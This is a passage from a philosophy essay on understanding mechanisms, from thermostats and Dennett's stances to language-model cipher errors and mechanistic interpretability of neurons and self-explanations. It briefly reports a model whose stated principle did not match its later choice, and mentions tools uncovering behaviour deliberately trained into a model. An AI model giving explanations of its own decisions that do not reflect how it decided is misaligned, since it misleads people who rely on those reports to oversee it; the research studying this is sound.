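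That last condition is hard to meet. The van der Waals equation adds little for someone who wants to know why a sealed can bursts in a fire. But a person who also knows when the size of the molecules starts to matter surely understands gases better than one who doesn't. She knows the truth that at low density, a gas behaves almost as it would if its molecules had no size. The propositional account can therefore replace the false law with this true conditional. Elgin could answer that the physicist still *reasons* with the false law and rarely thinks about the true conditional. This is not a serious problem for the mastery account. Piet treats steel teeth as perfectly rigid, and he gets the right answers because they bend too little to affect the results. His understanding would suffer only if he also treated the teeth of rubber gears as rigid.

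### When a principle only feels like a mechanism

People seem to find it hard to leave a pattern unexplained, and they often borrow an explanation from something familiar. They have compared the brain to a hydraulic machine, a clock, a telegraph network and a computer, largely following the technology of the day. Such a comparison can suggest good questions, but it can also be a *pseudo-mechanism*, which makes people feel they know how something works without letting them derive anything about it.

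Eighteenth-century chemists said that things burn by releasing a substance called phlogiston. Wood leaves a light ash, which fits the idea that something has escaped. But metals get heavier when they burn, and some chemists answered that phlogiston must have negative weight. Since they could assign it negative weight whenever they needed to, neither a loss nor a gain in weight could count against their theory. Even so, they were right that burning and rusting are the same sort of process, and chemists kept that idea after they gave up phlogiston.

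A false account of a mechanism can still lead to a definite result. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on the efficiency of heat engines while treating heat as a fluid that passes from hot things to cold ones. No such fluid exists, but physicists still accept his conclusion that the limit depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies.

Whether a principle is empty can also depend on who is using it. *The Epistemic Seduction of Markets*, published in The Raven, describes how its author learned, around the end of the Cold War, that people across the border in Czechoslovakia had had no paint for their houses because they had no free markets. The explanation seemed clear and convincing. It may be a good one for someone who can go on to say how a fixed price leaves shops empty, but it explains very little for someone who would have given it just as readily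 for any other misfortune there.

One test is to ask for the derivation before the outcome is known. In *Explaining social behavior* (2010), Elster complains that social scientists often find a formula that fits their data, think of a causal story for it, and then write as if they had started with the story. He calls this "bogus science". He suggests that they develop their explanation on part of the data and test it on the rest, or that journals accept only hypotheses that researchers deposited with the editor, say, two years earlier.

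This guards against stories made up afterwards, but a sailor with a barometer would pass it too. So the test should also require working out what would follow if some part of the mechanism were changed. For example, we could ask someone who blames the missing paint on the lack of free markets what would have happened if the state had doubled the price of paint and changed nothing else. Her explanation is more than a slogan if she can work out that the queues would have got shorter but the factories, with the same quotas, would have made no more paint.

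## Can one understand a mechanism by knowing its purpose?

People can often predict what a mechanism will do from its purpose, even if they know nothing about its parts. A mechanism is *teleological* if someone can derive its behaviour this way. The usual example is a thermostat.

### A thermostat and a lamp

Suppose the thermostat in a living room is set to 20 degrees on a winter day. Anyone who knows what thermostats are for can work out, without knowing what is inside one, that the room will stay near 20 even if the night gets colder, that the heating will run for longer if it does, and that turning the dial to 22 will bring the room to about 22.

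Now someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat. It warms the sensor by 5 degrees but hardly warms the room. Reasoning from the purpose still gives 20. But the device works by switching the heater on when the sensor is below 20 degrees and off when it is above, and with the lamp on,

sensor temperature = room temperature + 5

So the sensor reaches 20 when the room is only at 15. The heater switches off, and the room settles near 15.

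Even if the prediction from purpose includes an unstated hedge, "in normal conditions", that rules out a lamp beside the sensor, she can't tell from the purpose which conditions count as normal. A lamp across the room would make no difference, and neither would a loud radio right beside the sensor. To see that this lamp matters, she has to know that the device responds to heat at one particular spot.

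Knowing the parts also helps her work out what has gone wrong. Suppose the heater can keep the room at most 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. If it is −10 outside, the room can't get above 15, even without a lamp. Then the heater never switches off, whereas with the lamp it keeps switching off too early. Moving the lamp would fix only the second problem. Someone who knows only the purpose can tell that the room is too cold in both cases, but not why.

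### What is a purpose?

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. A thermostat, for example, is on the wall because such devices keep rooms warm. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, apply the idea to a fawn's white spots, which hide it from predators on sun-flecked ground. The fawn has spots because they also hid earlier fawns, which helped spots to spread. The benefits that caused the fawn to have spots are therefore in the past, even though the explanation seems to refer to a future benefit.

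Wright's definition implies that some things have odd functions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but passes out from the gas before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's definition releasing gas is its function, but that is surely not what the leak is for.

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that functions needn't explain why a thing is there. On his view, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. The heart's function is to pump, because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to circulate blood. One can identify this function without knowing how the heart came to be there. However, the heart's thumping also contributes to a doctor's capacity to diagnose the patient with a stethoscope, so on Cummins's account what counts as a function depends on which capacity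 one wants to explain.

In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow looked for purpose in a thing's present behaviour. They called behaviour teleological if it is subject to negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way. A torpedo that steers towards its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because there is no final state towards which it moves. Israel Scheffler raised the difficulty that a cat may wait for a mouse beside a mousehole when there is no mouse inside to send signals.

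The accounts differ on the lamp case. On Wright's account, the thermostat is failing, because it is there to keep the room at 20 degrees and the room is at 15. On the feedback account, its goal seems to be a sensor at 20, since its corrections restore that state, and it is succeeding. Cummins could say either, depending on the capacity in question. So a person who describes the purpose as "keeping the sensor at 20" can derive the right answer from purpose, but she could hardly have arrived at that description without finding out how the device works.

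### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made reasoning from purpose into an explicit method of prediction, which he called the *design stance*. He contrasted it with the *physical stance*, in which someone predicts what an alarm clock will do from its components and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it is an alarm clock and works as alarm clocks should, and so predicts that pressing certain buttons now will make it produce a loud noise some hours later. Dennett held that such predictions are made "irrespective of the physical constitution or condition of the innards", as Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote him. The method works only if the thing has the design one supposes and is working as its designer intended. It fails if the clock's battery is flat, if the clock is only a stage prop, or, in the case of a thermostat, if a nearby lamp warms it.

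Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the system as a rational agent. One works out what it should believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. This is how people predict a chess computer. They can't follow its circuits, but if only one legal move avoids checkmate, they can expect the computer to make it. The method fails when the system isn't rational enough, for example when a bug makes the program give away its queen. One then has to go back to the design or the physics.

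Dennett was willing to apply this stance even to thermostats. In its terms, the thermostat wants the room at 20 and believes the room is as warm as the sensor. With the lamp on, it falsely believes that a room at 15 is at 20, so it leaves the heater off. The stance gives the right answer here only to someone who already knows where the sensor is and how the lamp affects it.

Even so, these methods have an advantage, which William James described in 1890. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if something blocks them, they stay pressed against it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Because his goal stays fixed while his path changes, someone who knows what he wants can predict where he will end up without knowing what obstacles he will meet. Similarly, someone who knows a thermostat's setting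 can predict a room's temperature tomorrow without knowing the weather or who will open a window. Calculating it from the heat passing through each wall would require knowing both.

### What the two accounts say about purpose

On the propositional account, the person who knows only what a thermostat is for still knows something valuable. The conditionals she knows are true in ordinary conditions, and some are about interventions in Woodward's sense, since turning the dial changes the room's temperature. She also knows that some things, such as a slightly colder night, don't affect that temperature, and Dellsén counts such knowledge as part of understanding. But she knows no conditionals about the sensor or the switch, so on the best version of the account she doesn't understand how the thermostat works.

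The mastery account leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. She has a repeatable method, and it works for kinds of thermostats she has never seen. But the method starts from the thermostat's purpose instead of its parts, so it doesn't follow the steps by which the mechanism works.

Her method differs, though, from calculating a flagpole's height from its shadow, because a thermostat's purpose has a lot to do with why it is on the wall and why somebody connected a sensor to a heater in this way. If Wright is right, knowing the purpose means knowing something about the causes that put the mechanism there, not about the causes at work inside it. She therefore seems to understand something about the thermostat, but this may be either a different kind of understanding or the same kind of understanding of something else.

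### One kind of understanding or two?

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld distinguish *mechanistic* understanding, which draws on parts and processes, from *functional* understanding, which draws on functions and goals. For example, a fawn's spots can be explained mechanistically by genes or functionally by camouflage. Their weak thesis is that the two kinds of understanding have importantly different objects, and their strong thesis adds that they also involve different relations between the mind and the world.

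They have good evidence for the weak thesis. People treat functional explanations as causal. In a study by Lombrozo and Susan Carey, adults accepted that a thing had a property *for* some result only if they thought it probably wouldn't have had the property otherwise. But thinking about functions makes people pay less attention to mechanisms. Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne told people about an imaginary plant, the narp, whose speckles come from a certain gene and attract butterflies that help to pollinate it. When asked why narps have speckles, people could cite the gene, the butterflies or both. Those who cited the butterflies were more likely than others to expect a different plant that attracted butterflies to share further features of the narp's speckles, such as high contrast. For living things, they were also less likely to expect this of a plant that only had the same gene.

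In another of Lombrozo's studies, people read about a shrimp that eats three foods. Food A makes it reflect ultraviolet light, B would prevent A from doing so, and C stops B. The reflection depends on C, though C doesn't produce it directly. People were more willing to call C a cause if they had read that reflecting the light helps the shrimp regulate its temperature, and that the shrimp evolved to eat A and C for this reason. Once they knew the purpose, it mattered less to them whether a cause acted directly.

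Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point out that these differences don't establish two kinds of understanding. Statistics and geometry support different sorts of inference, but we don't usually say that people know them in different senses. Similarly, knowing that one is in danger feels very different from knowing that one is safe, but both are knowledge.

They offer two arguments for the strong thesis and call both tentative. One is that functional understanding brings in a standard. Someone who knows that an alarm clock is for waking its owner can judge whether it has done so well, while a bare causal process can't go well or badly. The standard also depends on a point of view, since good camouflage is desirable for the fawn but not for the mountain lion. They conclude that functional understanding is partly like a desire, because it includes some sense of how the world would be better. This doesn't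 seem to follow. A hunter can understand that a fawn's spots serve to hide it without wanting them to work. He only needs to know what would count as success, which is another fact about fawns.

The other argument is that functional understanding makes weaker demands on the facts. A person may be satisfied that the clock beeped to wake its owner without knowing whether it runs on electricity or compressed air. The functional explanation requires only that some suitable process was at work, whereas a mechanistic explanation has to specify, at least roughly, which one. This is true of the clock, but a functional explanation still depends on what actually happened in the thing's history, if not on its inner workings. If spots had never hidden a single fawn from a predator, the functional explanation of the spots would be false, however plausible it sounded. The weak thesis is better supported.

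### Who knows more?

Most people seem to think that knowing how a thing works is a greater achievement than knowing what it is for. In *Children's unexpected inferences across knowledge types*, McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024) showed pictures of things such as a laser welder or a fish's swim bladder to 90 people: 30 children aged six or seven, 30 aged eight or nine, and 30 adults. Each picture was paired with two twins, one who knew what the thing was for and another who knew how it worked. When asked which twin knew more about the thing, all three age groups chose the second twin more often than chance.

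In a second study, the researchers told 89 people that one twin knew both how the thing worked and what it was for, and asked which twin it was. Adults chose the twin who knew the mechanism about 72% of the time, apparently because they thought that someone who knows how a thing works usually knows what it is for, but not the reverse. The youngest children chose that twin only 51% of the time, no more often than by chance.

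*Strong but wrong* (2024), by the same researchers, then tested whether the adults were right. It taught 80 adults either the function or the mechanism of an unfamiliar thing and asked three multiple-choice questions about each. Guessing would score 0.75 out of three on average.

| Lesson | Correct answers about function (of 3) | Correct answers about mechanism (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | 2.75 | 1.97 |
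| Mechanism only | 2.13 | 2.34 |

The adults who had learnt only what the thing was for got nearly two of the three mechanism questions right. In a related study, people with no lesson got only about 1.1 right. So people can infer mechanism from function, although most adults in a separate survey thought it was easier to infer function from mechanism. In a similar study with 125 children, eight- and nine-year-olds who had learnt only the function did better than chance on the mechanism questions, but six- and seven-year-olds didn't.

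These people may not have understood the mechanisms. They only had to choose between given answers, and the pictures in the lessons may have shown some of the workings. One question for the children was whether a fish goes deeper or higher when its swim bladder gets bigger. A child could make a good guess if they had heard that the bladder helps the fish stay still in the water and had played with a balloon in the bath.

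But that guess also shows how knowing a mechanism's purpose can lead to understanding how it works. The child combines what the bladder is for with what she knows about floating, and reaches a claim about how the bladder works. Someone could do the same with the thermostat. If it keeps the room at 20 degrees in all weathers, something in it must respond to temperature, and it can respond only to the temperature where it is. Someone who has worked this out from the thermostat's purpose understands enough of the mechanism to see that the lamp will cause trouble.

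### Predicting a language model's errors from its training

Some birds store seeds in the ground and retrieve them months later, so one would expect them to remember places well. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely on stored seeds much less. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Embers of Autoregression* to introduce what they call the teleological approach, which they then apply to language models. Developers train these models mainly to predict the next word of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected the models to make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, or when the task rarely appears online, even if the task is no harder.

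They tested this with shift ciphers, among other tasks. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and to decode it one moves them back. The argument that the likelihood of the answer should matter starts from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output, given an input, is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

If the shift is known, only one message fits the coded text. The first factor should then be zero for every other message, however common that message is. But a trained network's estimates are rarely perfect. With a shift of 13, the coded forms of "chanted" and "changed" differ by one letter. Suppose a model gives the coded word a probability of 0.9 if the original was "chanted" and 0.1 if it was "changed", but "changed" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. The products are then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for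 "changed", so "changed" comes out as more probable. GPT-4 made this mistake when it decoded a sentence about names that people had chanted "for security reasons". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the problem has this form and that one should expect such errors from any system that solves it imperfectly, not that models actually carry out this calculation.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the 2024 journal version, largely confirmed this for five models of the time. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences but only 13% when they were unlikely. It also got at least half right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common online, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. A person who knew how to move letters back 13 places could move them back 12 just as well. Claude 3, however, also did well with some rare shifts,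 which suggests that it had a more general way of decoding. Both models had the same training task, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the task.

Someone who predicts the model's output from what the user wants, a correctly decoded message, will get it wrong, just as someone who goes by what the householder wants will wrongly expect the room to be at 20. It is better to predict the output from what training fitted the model to do. This also fits Wright's account of function. Training adjusts a model's weights to make the right next word more probable, so the weights have their present values because of how well they predict text.

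McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, later tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had also trained to reason step by step. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely, so a message's likelihood still had a large effect. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, but when the researchers made two of these tasks harder, it again did better on the common version. They argue that their approach predicts this mixture for a model trained both to reason and to predict text. That may be right, but it makes the approach harder to test, because one can attribute good performance to the training in reasoning and bad performance to the training in prediction. The approach still rules out some results, such as a model decoding unlikely sentences better than likely ones.

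The effect of task rarity seems to have shrunk further. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports results for all 25 possible shifts. With a simple instruction to reason, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words and o3-mini 98.4%. All the words were likely ones, so these results don't test the effect of unlikely words. Model size may be part of the reason for the improvement on rare tasks. In controlled experiments on models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that larger models learnt rare tasks that smaller ones missed. But rare *words* can still reduce accuracy. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether six models could judge if sentences were grammatical. For one type of passive sentence, their accuracy dropped from 91% with common words to 76% with the rarest, one of the largest falls in the study.

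By autumn 2026, models could break ciphers without being given the key. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how an engineer used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. A bias towards likely text does not hinder this work, because a codebreaker without the key has to guess what the message probably says. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how the same model guessed that a German message contained the place name Rosenow twice, wrote software to simulate the Enigma machine, and searched for a key that fitted the guess. McCoy and colleagues had suggested two years earlier that running code might get around the models' sensitivity to probability.

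Neither success shows whether that sensitivity has gone, since nobody compared likely messages with unlikely ones. The successes do show that the training task has become a poorer guide to what a model will do. Someone who knew that GPT-6 Astra had learnt to predict text might have expected it to struggle with random-looking letters. The intentional stance would have given a better prediction. Like Romeo at the wall, the model found another way to reach its goal. An observer who asked what a capable agent would do to read the message could have expected the model to succeed, though not to build its own Enigma machine.

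## Does predicting a neural network's outputs show that one understands it?

People can predict what a language model will do from its training, or by treating it as a rational agent, without knowing what happens inside it. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. But they often test an explanation by checking whether someone who has it can predict what the network, or one part of it, would do. Nora would do well on such a test as long as the questions came from her list.

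### Describing a neuron

The units of a neural network are called neurons. As the network reads a text, each neuron has a level of activity, or *activation*, for every word or piece of a word. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 saw five passages that made it especially active, and wrote a short description of what it seemed to respond to. GPT-4 then received only the description and predicted the neuron's activations on other passages. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the score as

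score = correlation between predicted and actual activations

A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The score depends heavily on which passages are used. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose GPT-4 describes the unit as responding to "stop", and the test passage is "We don't stop here". GPT-4 predicts activations of 0, 0, 10 and 0, which are all correct, so the score is 1. If we add "The bus stop is closed", GPT-4 wrongly predicts another 10 on "stop", and the correlation over all nine words falls to 0.66.

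OpenAI, which published the work, reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they may have no short description. When Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, the average score rose to 0.718.

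Even the high-scoring descriptions were often wrong about when a neuron was active. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used new sentences to test 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. When a word fitted the description, the neuron was active only 64% of the time, and when the neuron was active, the word fitted the description only half the time. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

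Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a perfect score. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", which GPT-4 describes as responding to "2000" and "2001". The score comes from ten passages, five that made the neuron most active and five random ones. If, say, one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

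So the description would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, although it is wrong about one of the two years. OpenAI warned that the descriptions express only a correlation and could do very badly on unusual texts.

Researchers have since turned from single neurons to *features*, patterns of activity that they often find with a method called a sparse autoencoder. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) looked for descriptions of features that hold across a wider range of texts. The scoring has changed less, and both *NeuronScope* (2026) and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still use the correlation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also found that most of the variation in scores comes from how researchers set up the procedure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that a score can be perfectly repeatable but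 measure the wrong thing. It checks several other scores on artificial models whose features are known in advance, but descriptions in words need real text, so nobody can check their scores this way.

Vague descriptions are also a problem because, as with hedged principles about markets, the prediction depends on who is applying the words. Over 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Vagueness can even raise a description's score. *From Input to Output* (2026) judges a description partly by which words become more likely when researchers stimulate the feature. An early version of its score was easy to game, because a broad enough description covered every candidate word. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations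 than English.

### Changing a part

A description can also be right about when a neuron is active but wrong about what it does. A neuron might be active whenever a text mentions a year yet have no effect on the network's output, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. To find out whether the neuron has an effect, researchers have to intervene on it, in Woodward's sense.

Bills and colleagues had a test of this kind, which they regarded as better than the correlation. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 had predicted from the description, and measured how far this shifted the network's probabilities for the next word. In simplified form,

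score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations ÷ shift with the neuron's average activation)

If the predicted activations shift the output by 0.02 and the average activation shifts it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. But this test takes a lot of computing, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Huang and colleagues used a more specific intervention. A network that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. They run the network on "The year after 2000 is", copy the activation of a neuron that supposedly represents years, and insert it into the same neuron while the network reads the 2023 prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the network should now answer 2001. They measure the percentage of these swaps that produce the predicted answer.

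They did this for groups of neurons that GPT-4 had linked to numbers, verbs, times and places. Swapping the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions worked about as often as swapping neurons picked at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Swapping neurons whose activity tracked the relevant words worked far better than either. Changing a single neuron did not have the predicted effect in any task.

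That last result doesn't prove that every description was wrong. Hundreds of neurons may carry the same information, so changing only one of them makes no difference. Similarly, Carl would still have died if Anne hadn't shot him, because Bob shot him too, but Anne's shot still mattered. The comparison with randomly chosen neurons is more damaging because it suggests that the descriptions barely helped find the neurons that matter.

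Passing an intervention test is better evidence than a high correlation. When Li and colleagues altered the Othello network's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to match, so it must have been using that representation. But the test doesn't show how a network gets from a board to a legal move, or from 2000 to 2001. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, it shows that an arrow connects one stage to the next, but not what activity the arrow stands for.

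### Predicting answers from explanations

Language models can also explain their own answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether these explanations let a reader predict how the model would answer altered questions, a property they call *counterfactual simulatability*. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The main measure is

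precision = correct predictions ÷ altered questions to which the explanation implies an answer

On yes-or-no questions of this sort, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, compared with 91.5% for people's explanations of their own answers. Explanations that readers found more convincing were no better for prediction (the correlation was about 0.01).

A reader might have predicted many of these answers without any explanation, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much an explanation improves on that:

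gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

One study asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, then asked about another patient who differed in one or two respects. Five other language models tried to predict the second answer. Gains in accuracy were measured as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of 10/30, or a third. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

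These are real gains, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car go straight, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men.

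Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. Such knowledge may account for the difference, but most of the gain must have another source. The other model had no access to the steps that produced the original answer, so its explanation can't have been a report of them. Perhaps the models decide by similar criteria, or perhaps any sensible explanation helps a predictor guess what a model will do.

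People seem to benefit less from a model's explanations of its own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, except that the overconfidence here came from reading an explanation. Some people first predicted correctly, then changed their minds because of a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

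### Finding out what made the difference

The studies so far start from an explanation and look for questions to test it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from something odd a model has done and change the prompt to find out why. For example, Gemma 3 had to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, for instance giving it as 2 to 9. When the experimenters renamed the two parameters *a* and *b*, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

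They then tested whether tools that read a network's activations help to predict the results of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read what the model had written and estimated whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. In some runs Claude could also use one of three tools, including a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of its features. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases in which the edit had an effect.

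So the tools mostly gave Claude facts about what was active, but it needed a conditional about what would happen if something changed. The result doesn't rule out finding such conditionals inside the network. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude read-only access because letting it change the activations would have come close to letting it run the experiment. They say the relationship might lie in the network's weights, or that better tools might find it in the activations. The same kinds of tools have helped uncover odd behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, where an unexpected concept often reveals the behaviour.

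The explanation of Gemma's mistake is a true conditional about an intervention, and a programmer could use it to get better answers. But it is about the prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues say they don't offer it as an account of the model's internal computation. Gemma might be recalling similar code in which the names did mark the range, or it might start the arithmetic and not finish it. Renaming the parameters could prevent the mistake in either case.

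### Right outputs, wrong steps

The man who believes that meshed gears turn the same way predicts the last of three gears correctly, because his two errors cancel out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, have a distinction that fits his case. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful to a network if it gives the same outputs. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that

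sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

where xᵢ stands for the network's activations at that layer and sᵢ for what the explanation implies they should be. If we treat each gear as a layer, the man's explanation passes the first test and fails the second at the middle gear.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, such an explanation is about the network itself, refers to things that are really in it, traces how one step causes the next, and could turn out to be false. The explanation of Gemma's mistake is falsifiable, but it doesn't qualify because it refers to nothing inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be "runnable", meaning that someone could turn them into a working program. That sounds much like the method in the mastery account. However, they say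 that a person understands something by grasping an accurate explanation of it, and they leave open what grasping is.

Their definition is better at ruling out explanations that get the steps wrong than those that fail on rare inputs. An explanation could match every layer on ordinary text and fail on text outside the chosen set, just as the description "2000 and 2001" fails on "2001". Matching the steps is also too easy, because the network's own weights match them perfectly. Chen and colleagues note that people can hardly predict anything from the weights, even though they are a completely faithful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be compressed in a way that helps people understand. They admit that their whole project depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the methods by which networks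 generalise.

Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that for many networks nobody can give a true explanation of a particular decision. He thinks something can still help people understand a network without being strictly true or stated in sentences. He recommends simpler models that approximate the network, and compares them to the idealisations that Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". For a doctor, such a model might be a short flowchart that nearly always gives the same diagnosis as the network. Páez also thinks the right aid depends on who needs it, since a doctor or a parole officer isn't trying to understand the network as a computer scientist would.

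Páez rules out true explanations partly on the grounds that training involves randomness and nobody can trace a decision through the hidden layers. This seems too strong. Randomness in training doesn't hide the steps of the finished network, and as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can record or change any activation as precisely as they like. The difficulty is making sense of so many numbers. But Páez is right that a picture or flowchart may help where a full explanation wouldn't, and the propositional account can allow for this if the doctor knows where the approximation holds.

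But the flowchart could mislead her in a way that the ideal gas law doesn't mislead a physicist. Suppose the network relies on a patient's blood pressure and the flowchart uses age. Because older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, the two might give the same result for nearly every patient. They would give different results for a young patient with high blood pressure, and the doctor would also be wrong about why the network had flagged her older patients. The gas law leaves out a small influence, whereas this flowchart replaces the right cause with the wrong one. A flowchart that used blood pressure but rounded it to the nearest ten would be much more like the gas law.

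Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features depending on how researchers set them up, and many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and that the best division depends on one's purpose, such as controlling a network's outputs or detecting deception. This conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has a unique ideal explanation. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi could keep their test of matching steps without that claim, because once someone has chosen a division, it is still a factual question whether the parts do what her explanation implies.

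Williams and colleagues also think it is misleading to contrast the study of behaviour with the study of mechanisms. They accept that different methods can produce the same outputs, so success at a task doesn't show how a network does it. But researchers usually find out what an internal part does by changing it and watching the network's behaviour. Behaviour also shows them what needs explaining, and unusual cases and patterns of error can reveal which method a network is using. In Hegarty's experiments on pulleys, for example, people's delays and mistakes were evidence that they worked through the system piece by piece.

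Gemma's mistake could start the same sort of inquiry. A researcher who looked only at Gemma's activations would have little reason to suspect that the names of two parameters caused the mistake. Once she has run the renaming experiment, she knows which two prompts to compare, and can look for the parts of the network whose activations differ between them. She could then copy the activation of one part at a time from the run with *a* and *b* into the run with *max* and *min*, and see whether Gemma gets the range right.

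## How far can a neural network's behaviour be derived from its parts?

Copying activations from one run to another can show which parts of Gemma matter to its mistake about randomNum. The mastery account sets a higher standard because it requires a method for deriving the network's behaviour from its parts. Researchers have come closest to meeting this standard with very small networks that do sums.

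### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 makes 1. Their main network added numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 after 112. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

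Nobody had given the network a method, so the researchers had to work one out from its weights and activations. The method is easiest to follow on a clock with five numbers, 0 to 4. If the inputs are 3 and 4, they add up to 7, and subtracting a full round of 5 leaves 2.

The network first places each number on a circle. Each step is a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The network represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle. It then combines these to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using a rule from school trigonometry:

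cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

This gives (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809. A similar rule gives a sine of 0.588. Together they mark the position at 144 degrees, which is where 2 sits. Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score:

score = cos(2π(7 − c)/5)

| Possible answer (c) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

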